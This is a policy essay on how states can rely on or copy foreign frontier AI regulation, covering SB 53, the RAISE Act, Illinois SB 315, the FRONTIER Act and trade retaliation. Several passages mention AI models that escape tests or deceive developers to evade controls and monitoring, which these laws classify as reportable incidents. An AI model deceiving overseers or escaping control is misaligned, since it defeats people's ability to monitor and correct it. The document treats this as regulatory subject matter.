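On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, a flight-control system had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Regulators in other countries had accepted the FAA's certificate after narrower reviews.

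China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March. On the same day, the FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU grounded it on 12 March anyway. Canada followed on 13 March, and the FAA grounded it later that day.

The authorities that acted first did so before they knew why the aircraft had crashed. They knew only that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had gone down within five months in apparently similar ways, but their laws let them act on suspicion. If those laws had required proof of a defect, the authorities could not have acted that week.

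However, they did not use this power after the first crash. The FAA responded to that crash by ordering changes to the flight manual, and other authorities continued to rely on its judgement until the second. Trust in the FAA was slow to return. It cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but the EU's aviation agency conducted its own review and waited until January 2021, and China waited until December 2021.

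An AI regulator would often have less information than an aviation regulator. An airliner crash is public knowledge within hours, but a developer may be the only one to know that its model escaped from a test. For AI, a right to be told about incidents is therefore at least as important as a right to act on them.

### What exists for frontier AI in 2026

National AI institutes already work together on methods for testing models through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was founded in 2024 under another name. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (AI Security Institute, 2026). China is not a member, so the network includes only one of the two main home states.

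The network ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, followed by a third exercise on AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that Britain, Singapore and Japan led the third, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute lists nine participants, not including the United States. The purpose was to improve the tests, so the results did not clear any model for sale.

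In July 2026 the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), which gives shared advice on matters such as setting a test's objectives and choosing evaluations. The advice came out of a period when members were still looking for common ground. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, NIST (2026), the parent body of the American testing centre, described a "preliminary consensus" and said the centre would continue to advocate for US interests.

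Mutual recognition requires common testing methods, because small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score considerably. But even a well-run test cannot yet certify that a model is safe the way regulators certify aircraft. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot give confident assurance that a system is safe. A regulator could still act on any credible foreign finding that a model is dangerous, but require more than one clean result before accepting that the model is safe.

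California's SB 53 is the clearest example of a frontier AI law that accepts compliance with another government's standard. Under California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If a developer declares to the office that it intends to follow the designated federal standard, California treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets that standard.

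A developer that chooses this route breaks California law if it fails to meet the federal standard, so even voluntary federal guidance can become binding on it. The office must also revoke the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions. Both features are worth copying.

The clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer must still publish a safety framework under California's own rules, and it does not apply to foreign law. The federal standard need not require developers to report to California, so the state could accept one under which its own officials are not told of incidents. A foreign legislature adapting the clause should require copies of the reports. A suitable federal standard may come from the White House's new AI task force, which announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s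 testing of AI models*, 2026). California would have to find that standard equivalent before accepting it.

The EU's AI Act allows foreign testing bodies to assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the Union, but its chapter on general-purpose models contains no similar provision. A developer can't satisfy Article 55 merely by showing that an American or British authority has approved its model.

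Governments have also signed agreements with each other. In 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to cooperate on testing, and their institutes jointly examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI that year. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that covers information sharing, coordinated evaluations and technical standards (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The following month, Britain and Norway issued a joint statement of intent that includes AI security (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026) describes proposals for a partnership between Britain and the EU that would cover AI and cybersecurity.

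No published agreement lets a frontier model's approval in the EU, Britain or the United States count as compliance in another of the three. Such an agreement would have little to recognise, because although the EU has binding safety duties for frontier models, Britain has no frontier AI law and the United States has no federal one. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to models, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

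Regulators also lack a way to exchange confidential reports. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Foreign regulators are not among these recipients, so even a government that trusted California's supervision would have no clear right to see its findings.

### Certifying whole countries

The number of agreements between pairs of states grows quickly as more states take part. Ten states would need 45 for each to have one with every other. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a single International AI Organization instead. It would set minimum standards and certify states that had adopted them in law and could enforce them. National regulators would continue to supervise the companies.

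Members would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to those states. For example, if a developer in an uncertified state sold its model to a Canadian software firm, members would refuse the firm's products as well as the model, even if Canada was certified.

Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example of a standard, that each state should license AI companies, large data centres and models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations. They expected this threshold to need regular adjustment. It is a tenth of the EU's present threshold and a hundredth of California's.

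States would have reasons to join under the proposal. Certification would protect their companies' access to members' markets and perhaps to chips. A small state without expert inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, while keeping the power to punish them. In the stronger version, a state must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. International agreements often fail because each member hopes that another will punish violators. Under this version, the restrictions would apply automatically unless a government acted to stop them.

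The model comes from aviation, shipping and money laundering controls, where international bodies already assess states. But Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. They also warn that if a key state left the stronger version, others might follow until little of it was left.

A leading AI state that never joined would cause much the same problem. The 2023 proposal assumed that such states had begun to regulate AI and would probably adopt licensing or something similar. The United States has since ruled out mandatory federal licensing, so it would fail the suggested standard. Members would then have to give up American models and most products built with them, which could include much ordinary software. They would probably grant the United States an exemption, and would then find it hard to refuse China one.

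A smaller club of aligned states could start sooner and share secrets more easily, though it would have less legitimacy elsewhere. It could begin by refusing uncertified models in government contracts and critical infrastructure, which would cost its members much less than a general import ban. It might also assess California's regulation separately from the federal government's. Insurance is a partial precedent. American states supervise insurers, yet the EU has an agreement with the United States on how far each relies on the other's supervision.

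### What can go wrong, and what an emergency power can fix

The home state's regulator may protect that state's industry. The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, shows how an agency's independence can weaken without any change in the law. ABC News reports that in 2026 the centre lost two directors within months, stopped publishing its research and began reporting informally to the White House. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says the administration reportedly planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

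A foreign government can't judge tests it isn't allowed to see. Before relying on the centre, it would want access to unpublished results and a promise to be told of any change in who approves them.

Even friendly authorities may hesitate to share test reports, which can reveal trade secrets or explain how to misuse a model, and which a home state may treat as matters of national security. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from nuclear inspection, where a few staff see sensitive intelligence under strict confidentiality rules. They accept that governments will still withhold some information that would make everyone safer if shared.

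The home state can also cut off cooperation. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A developer could easily release a model during even that short an interruption.

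A home state may stop supervising altogether. The EU's 2023 adequacy decision for the United States relied partly on an American privacy oversight board, which lost its quorum in January 2025 after the White House removed three members. The adequacy decision stayed in force. An AI regulator could avoid this by making its recognition of a foreign authority lapse automatically if that authority loses its funding, legal powers or access to models.

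The state can use emergency orders for dangers that arise between reviews, under a backstop like the one Caputo and colleagues proposed for Britain. The statute should say that foreign approval is no defence against such an order. It should let the regulator suspend an AI model on reasonable suspicion, as aviation authorities did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The suspension should last for a fixed period, such as 30 days. The regulator would then have to publish its reasons and either justify an extension in court or lift the order. Limits like these make it harder to use the power as leverage in trade disputes.

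An emergency power answers only some of the objections to relying on a foreign regulator. It lets a state act when the foreign regulator won't, but it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded, and the state's own regulator has to know about a danger before it can respond. If that regulator has left all testing to others, it may also lack the skill to recognise a danger. It can keep that skill by repeating a sample of the foreign tests, which would also show whether the foreign results are still reliable.

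## Writing rules that other countries copy

A state that relies on a foreign regulator needs that regulator's law to be good. It can sometimes help by passing a law that other legislatures choose to copy. Doing so requires no authority abroad, because each legislature that copies the law binds only companies it could already regulate, and its own officials enforce it. A copy is most useful in a developer's home state, where officials can inspect the data centre, question the staff and collect the fine.

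When other states pass laws like the EU's, lawyers call it the de jure Brussels effect. It doesn't depend on whether companies have already applied the EU's rule worldwide.

### Why governments copy one another

Political scientists call the spread of laws between governments policy diffusion, and they usually distinguish four mechanisms:

- In learning, a government looks at what a rule has achieved elsewhere and adopts it because it worked.
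- In imitation, a government adopts a rule because a respected or similar government has it, without checking the results.
- In competition, a government adopts a rule to win or keep trade and investment.
- In coercion, a more powerful state or institution makes the rule a condition of something the government needs, such as a loan or a trade deal.

Learning and imitation count as influence by example, while competition works through markets and coercion through power. The political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied smoking restrictions in 675 American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found that all four can operate at once. The effect of imitation faded soonest, and larger cities were less likely to imitate.

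The GDPR, the EU's usual success story, also spread for mixed reasons. Crum (2025) notes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism* that it inspired California's 2018 consumer privacy law and Brazil's 2020 data protection law. But countries also wanted to meet the EU's standard so that personal data could keep flowing to and from Europe. Copying the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models brings no such benefit, because a developer still has to satisfy the EU even if its home state has copied the Act in full. The GDPR is therefore a poor guide to how far the AI Act will spread.

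### From California to Washington

The best-documented chain of copying in frontier AI law begins with California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It mainly requires large developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, publish the document and follow it. In September 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to SB 53, and members of Congress introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026.

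| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the basic duties | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Same |
| Who has the heavier duties | Those with revenue above $500 million a year | Same | Same | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years; more duties above $5 billion and $10 billion |
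| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Same as Illinois |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Every year, plus continuous checks by a licensed verifier for the largest |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None | Yes | None |
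| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

Under the three state laws, a developer must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

New York's legislature passed its version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. She and the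 bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised in December, and she signed the final text in March 2026.

New York copied California's definitions, the ten topics that a safety framework must cover, and the required contents of the report that accompanies each model. New York's requirements for these documents are slightly stricter, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' requirements identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

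New York tightened other parts more clearly. Its 72-hour deadline starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the company can't delay the report by prolonging its investigation. Unlike California, New York requires developers that report under an approved federal standard to send the state a copy of each report. Its officials may pass reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase that isn't expressly limited to American ones, unlike California's list of recipients.

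New York's final law is stricter than California's, but copying California made it weaker than the version New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York also left out California's whistleblower rules. Bores's office said that New York labour law already covered most of the same conduct, while CSIS considers the omission a missed opportunity.

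Illinois legislators took the whistleblower rules from California and the 72-hour deadline, disclosure statement and higher fine for repeat violations from New York. They then added an annual audit, which both states had dropped from earlier drafts. Under the bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

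The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps most of the states' definitions but drops the requirement that someone die or be injured before stolen model weights or loss of control count as an incident. A developer would have to report an agent that escaped from a test even if it hurt nobody. Heavier duties would also depend on spending on AI, so they would apply to some well-funded companies with little revenue.

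According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the states has this power. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as still before a House committee in September 2026.

CSIS thinks SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", because bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly became more like it after it passed. If so, a state gains more influence by enacting a law first than by proposing one first. It also helps if the law requires little that companies don't already do, since CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

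### How far the American lesson carries

American states can copy one another more easily than most countries can. Their legislators work in the same language and legal tradition, deal with the same companies and have coordinated some of their bills. A developer can also tell New York that it already complies with California's law, so a matching law puts little extra burden on anyone.

The last advantage does extend to other countries. But a country that copied SB 53 would mostly get documents that its officials can already read, because California makes developers publish them. It would mainly gain incident reports sent to its own authorities and the power to punish a company that didn't send them.

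A country copying these laws would need to rewrite other parts of the text. All three state laws let companies black out information to protect "the national security of the United States". If a Canadian legislature copied that clause word for word, companies could withhold information from Canadians to protect American security.

### What South Korea, Brazil and Vietnam took from the EU

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, a few months after the EU's AI Act entered into force. Like the EU's act, it puts heavier duties on AI used in sensitive areas such as health care, hiring and lending. It also requires labels on AI-generated content and requires large foreign companies to have a local representative. But it has no list of banned uses, its fines are far lower, and its training threshold follows the American figure, not the EU's.

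Brazil's Senate passed a bill that month that is closer to the European model. It would ban some uses and regulate high-risk ones. It goes further than the EU on copyright, because it would make developers pay for the works they use in training. It would also give people affected by an AI system a longer list of rights, including rights to an explanation and to contest a decision.

Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that also ranks systems by risk, but with only three levels. The law combines these rules with a national fund to develop the industry. Vietnam set a faster timetable than the EU. Its law took effect in March 2026, less than three months after it passed, with extra time for systems already in use. The EU had given companies at least two years to prepare for its high-risk rules and then proposed to postpone them.

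Korea's and Vietnam's laws therefore took effect before the European rules they resemble most. Neither country could have seen how those rules worked in practice, so "imitation" describes what they did better than "learning". All three countries mainly borrowed the EU's rules on how people use AI, which matter less to frontier developers than its rules on the models themselves.

American legislators have considered borrowing more directly, by citing foreign rules in their own laws. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as meeting one of the bill's safety duties if the developer agreed to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, the basis for the EU's code of practice. Citing the EU's requirements saves a lot of drafting, but officials in Brussels could change what Illinois law required. SB 315 allows developers to rely only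 on federal standards in this way.

### Mutual learning or a Brussels effect

Crum argues in the journal *Internet Policy Review* that the AI Act's influence abroad will look more like "experimentalist governance" than a Brussels effect. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed this theory, in which governments share broad goals but are unsure how to reach them. Each government tries its own approach, watches the others and copies selectively, and none sets the rules for the rest.

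Crum argues that AI's risks are much less certain than those of earlier digital technologies, so regulators have more reason to compare approaches before settling on one. Crum also expects the AI market to stay more fragmented than the social media market, with products that companies can easily adapt to each country. That seems right for applications such as medical software, but only a few companies make frontier models.

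Crum's other argument, about the Act's text, is stronger. The Act is hard to copy because much of it sets out procedures and leaves the actual standards to later documents. It also combines two systems, with national authorities supervising most high-risk uses and the AI Office in Brussels supervising general-purpose models under rules that legislators added after ChatGPT appeared. Crum expects other countries to copy single parts, such as the bans. Brazil's bans fit this prediction, while Korea and Vietnam took other parts.

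CSIS, an American think tank, reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes the resemblance between European and American frontier rules to people and organisations that worked on both. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on the code and co-wrote the expert report that followed Newsom's veto of the bill. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also gave EU negotiators a benchmark for their own computing threshold.

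Mutual influence describes the evidence better than a Brussels effect does. But "learning" overstates what happened, because hardly any of these laws had produced results when others borrowed from them. Crum's theory is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can say that governments learned what works if their laws grow alike, or that their circumstances differ if the laws don't. In August 2025, Crum offered a forecast rather than a study of what particular countries had done.

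### Telling copying from coincidence

Two legislatures may pass similar rules because one copied the other or because both faced the same problem. Four kinds of evidence help to tell these two explanations apart.

Shared wording is the easiest evidence of copying to check, and unusual choices are stronger evidence than common ones. New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines show little by themselves, because data breach laws have used that period for years. The definition of a catastrophe is stronger evidence, because New York's first version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and its final version uses California's figure of more than 50.

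Mistakes are even better evidence of copying. SB 53 keeps companies' summaries of internal risks out of public records, and cites the section that requires those summaries. The text published by the New York State Senate has a matching sentence that cites the corresponding section number. But New York had moved the requirement to the next section, so the sentence appears to cite the wrong one.

Dates can rule out copying, since a legislature can't copy a text that doesn't exist yet. The date of each clause matters more than the date of the law. Stated sources also help, although politicians may cite another law to make a bill look respectable, or hide its influence if it is unpopular at home. Two laws may also match because one campaign group gave the same text to both legislatures, in which case the second may never have looked at the first.

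The clause on deceptive models is a good test case. SB 53, as reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts it as a serious incident if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

- **Wording.** New York and Illinois have the same clause with the same two conditions, almost word for word. The federal bill has it with light editing.
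- **Order.** New York's June 2025 version defined incidents differently and had no such clause. It appeared there only after California had enacted it, and then in Illinois and the federal bill.
- **Stated sources.** Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says legislators modelled SB 315 on the California and New York laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors name all three state laws in their summary, though as laws their bill would displace.
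- **Drafters.** The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists three groups as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. CSIS adds that many of the same organisations worked on several state bills.

New York almost certainly copied the clause from California. Illinois could have taken it from either state, and the wording doesn't show which. The groups behind SB 53 may have brought the clause to the other states, but that would still be copying. The EU's code and SB 53 both require safety frameworks, but they share little wording and were drafted during the same months, so their resemblance is weak evidence that either side copied the other.

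### Drafting a law for others to use

A law is easier to copy if its main duties fit on a few pages. SB 53 sets up a group to plan a public computing cluster, but it does so in a separate section, so New York could copy the safety rules without that project. A drafter can put everything another country might want into one chapter and keep local projects out of it.

Definitions should work without local institutions. Any country can apply a test based on training compute or worldwide revenue. But the AI Act's system for high-risk products relies on European standards bodies and on market surveillance authorities in every member state, which a smaller country may not be able to reproduce. Where a law has to name an institution, the drafter can also describe its job, for example "an authority able to receive confidential reports at any hour".

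SB 53 includes criteria that are useful for writing rules other countries can copy. When California's technology department reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. A foreign legislature needs definitions that meet both criteria, because its officials can't easily inspect the developer's records.

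The United Nations has long drafted model laws for countries to adopt. Its 1985 model law on commercial arbitration comes with notes that explain each article, and more than 90 states have based legislation on it. The drafter of an AI law could publish similar notes to show which clauses depend on one another. If a country adopted the reporting duty without the fine that enforces it, its legislators could at least see what they had left out.

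Other governments can learn from a law only if they can see its results. California will publish its first summary of incident reports around January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. All three will combine the reports and remove names, which protects companies but may leave little to learn from. A regulator could add how many reports arrived late, what officials did in response and what the system cost to run. It should also publish failures, so that other governments can avoid repeating them.

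### What example can't do

Copying is slow compared with AI development. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but its duties on developers don't begin until January 2027. The UN's model law took decades to reach most of the states that now use it. A government worried about a model due for release next spring needs another method.

Copies also tend to leave out the parts that companies dislike most. New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS studied revived SB 1047's requirement for a full shutdown. Illinois's audits show that a copy can be stronger than the original, but drafters shouldn't count on it. When a foreign government says it has modeled its rules on a law, that law's drafters can check whether it kept the penalties and the reporting duty.

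The originating state cannot make another government copy its law or enforce the copy. It can also lose existing copies. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the federal law would displace much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted, and a foreign government that had based its own rules on those laws would have no say in the decision.

Governments copy weak provisions as easily as good ones. New York and Illinois both copied California's narrow definition of an incident, which leaves out most escapes that hurt nobody. They also copied a gap in the penalties. All three states require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but they can fine only large developers for failing to. The laws' central duty is also weak, because it requires companies to follow frameworks they write themselves. CSIS cites a SaferAI rating in which the best company scored 34%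 for risk management maturity.

A good law can also do harm when a country with weaker courts copies it. In 2017 Germany ordered large social networks to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours. Within weeks, members of Russia's parliament introduced a bill that Reporters Without Borders described as a copy of the German law. Russia lacked Germany's independent judges, who could limit how officials used the power.

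The FRONTIER Act's emergency power carries the same risk. Under the American bill, a first order would expire after 45 days, the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing, and the developer could go to court. Another government could copy the power to suspend a model, leave out those limits and use it against any chatbot that criticised the president.

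## Preparing for retaliation and conflicting laws

A developer's home state may try to stop a foreign AI law instead of copying it. It can punish the regulating state, for example with tariffs, or forbid its own companies to comply. It can also withhold something the regulating state needs, as the White House did in September 2026 when it asked developers to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. The United States has relied mostly on trade threats, while China now issues orders forbidding cooperation.

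### The American case against foreign digital rules

In the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (February 2025), President Trump argued that foreign governments were exerting "extraterritorial authority" over American technology companies and taking revenue that should benefit Americans. He promised tariffs and other responses to any foreign fine, tax or rule that is discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to take significant funds or intellectual property from American companies. Even a law that treats all companies alike can therefore provoke a response if Washington considers it disproportionate.

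Trump was mainly concerned with digital taxes and online platforms, but two of his instructions also fit frontier AI. Officials must consider any foreign practice that could make an American company jeopardise its intellectual property, which could include a regulator's demand for source code. They must also investigate whether EU or British rules encourage companies to develop products in ways that undermine free speech, which could include a rule on how a chatbot answers political questions. Trump also told the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to set up a process for companies to report foreign rules that harm them.

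The free-speech complaint is mostly about rules that change what Americans see. Time's *New U.S. Visa Restrictions Target Foreign Officials Over Social Media ‘Censorship’* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's objection to officials who demand "global content moderation policies" from American platforms. A rule that applies only to local users avoids much of this complaint. But a government that hopes for a Brussels effect wants companies to change their models everywhere, including in the United States.

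The American complaint about unequal treatment is strongest for the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts special competition rules on the largest platforms. By 2024 the European Commission had applied it to seven companies, six of which had American parents. On 23 July 2026 the Commission announced another large fine on Google. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer replied in *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that Google's EU fines alone add up to more than 2% of the EU's budget. He also called two recent DMA decisions a "de facto forced technology transfer". He could easily make the same complaint if a European regulator demanded a model's weights.

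The complaint is weaker for frontier safety rules because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place similar duties on the same developers. A size threshold covers mostly American companies because most of the largest developers outside China are American.

### What Washington threatened and what it did

Most American threats rely on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs or restrictions. Trump turned to this power after the Supreme Court ruled that his 2025 tariffs exceeded his authority (Hallam, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*). An investigation usually takes months, so the other government gets some warning.

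| Date | Occasion | American response | Known change to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Canada's digital services tax | Broke off trade talks | Canada dropped the tax two days later |
| September 2025 | EU fine of $3.5 billion on Google | Threatened a Section 301 investigation | None |
| December 2025 | EU digital taxes and platform rules | Threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies | None |
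| December 2025 | European efforts against online hate and disinformation | Barred five Europeans from the United States | None |
| July 2026 | EU fine of €890 million on Google | Threatened a Section 301 investigation and a "substantial" tariff | None |
| October 2026 | Enforcement of the DMA | Refused to lower existing tariffs on steel and other goods | None by late October |

Canada's tax is the clearest case of a government changing a rule under this pressure. Canada had more to lose from a trade dispute than the EU did, because it sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while the EU sends about a fifth.

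The threats against the EU have so far led to less. *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines* (Fortnam, 2025) reports the first one in the table. In December 2025, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, USTR named European companies that it said had long enjoyed free access to the American market, including the French AI developer Mistral. A dispute over platforms could thus hurt an AI company that had no part in it. Seven months later, Trump was still promising to open an investigation. USTR's press releases from 23 July to 11 August and from 18 September to 6 November list no investigation of EU digital rules. USTR (2026) issued Section 301 findings against 14 economies in November, but they concerned excess factory capacity.

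The threats can still do harm. A few hours before Trump's July threat, his administration imposed new tariffs on the EU and many other countries, which it justified by pointing to forced labour in supply chains. Once a tariff exists, a government can use it as leverage in other disputes. Penfrat (2026) cites an October POLITICO report that Washington would not lower its tariffs on European steel unless Brussels softened enforcement of the DMA.

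On 23 December 2025, Washington imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation (Fortune, 2025). Only Breton had been a regulator. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the State Department used a provision that excludes people whose entry could have serious foreign policy consequences. The provision can be used without a trade investigation, and it affects individuals rather than industries. An AI regulator should therefore warn its staff and outside evaluators of the risk, and can issue decisions in its own name rather than theirs.

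It is harder to tell whether American pressure has changed EU law. The EU narrowed its supply-chain laws on human rights and the environment, but Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) attributes this to pressure from businesses and adds that the United States wanted deeper cuts. When Greer complained about digital enforcement in December 2025, European officials pointed out that they had begun to delay or ease some upcoming rules, according to Semafor's *US ‘disappointed’ with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025). The proposed delays to the AI Act did not cover its duties for frontier models.

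Supporters of retaliation also see little change. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, sets out how the US could act against the DMA. About a month later, ITIF complained that the EU's general approach to American companies had not changed despite repeated warnings.

Softer enforcement would be harder to detect than an amended law, because officials can open fewer cases or demand less from companies. A legislature can look for this by comparing how many cases its regulator opened, closed and settled before and after a threat of retaliation.

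The United States has not yet retaliated against a frontier safety rule. *US-EU trade tensions persist over digital taxes, other issues* (Dress, 2026) lists newly proposed EU AI rules among the disputes still unresolved in June 2026. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would better test whether the United States responds to enforcement of a safety rule as it does to a fine on Google.

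### Estimating the risk before introducing a bill

The likely damage from retaliation depends more on a country's trade than on its AI industry. Officials can start by listing the exports that a tariff would hit hardest, then the public services that rely on the home state's models, chips or cloud companies. They should also list other open disputes with the home state, because the US government has linked a steel dispute to rules for online platforms. If the worst affected industry is politically powerful, it may force the government to retreat, and the home state can predict this.

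Before the bill is final, officials can ask developers which clauses they would report to their home governments. A company that objects to handing over source code may accept a test on its own computers instead. Officials also need to know whether China would forbid Chinese developers from giving the answers the bill requires.

A government should decide in advance which provisions it would give up under pressure. If it would abandon the whole law at the first tariff threat, it is better off passing a narrower law it can keep.

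### The reply from Europe and others

The European Commission usually answers that its rules apply to every company that does business in the EU, wherever the company is based. On this view, a developer that sells in Europe accepts European law, just as a European carmaker accepts American safety rules when it sells in Ohio. France and Germany accused Washington of unacceptable intimidation after the visa bans, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025).

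The United States also regulates conduct abroad. American sanctions deter European banks from dealing with Iran, and American chip rules can cover a sale between a Taiwanese factory and a Malaysian data centre. For more than two weeks in June 2026, an American order kept foreigners, wherever they were, from using Anthropic's newest models.

These replies work well against the claim that a state should never regulate beyond its borders. They don't apply to the complaint that a particular rule is discriminatory or disproportionate, which has to be judged on the details of the rule. The argument about market access also doesn't help a regulator whose law covers developers with no local sales.

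### Laws that forbid compliance

A blocking statute forbids or discourages compliance with another state's extraterritorial rules. The EU adopted one in 1996, after the US Congress passed laws that punished foreign companies for some kinds of business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. European companies may not comply with the American laws listed in the statute's annex, and European courts may not enforce judgments based on them. Companies can sue to recover losses that the listed laws cause. A company that would suffer serious damage by refusing to comply can ask the European Commission for an exemption.

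The blocking statute seemed to help at first. American presidents suspended the right to sue foreign companies under the Cuba law until 2019. But the EU had also started a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), so the suspensions can't be attributed to the statute alone.

The EU's blocking statute, which bans EU companies from complying with listed foreign laws, worked poorly after the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. The EU added the renewed sanctions to the list, but the French oil company Total and other large firms left Iran anyway because they needed American banks and customers. *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021) concerned whether a German company could end its contracts with an Iranian bank that was under American sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban applies even without an order from an American official. It also told national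 courts to consider whether enforcing the ban would cause the company disproportionate losses.

China issued its blocking rules in January 2021 but did not use them for more than five years. Until then, Beijing quietly let its largest companies comply with American sanctions so they could keep access to American finance, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 May 2026 the commerce ministry issued its first order under the rules, forbidding compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese refineries that Washington accuses of involvement in the Iranian oil trade.

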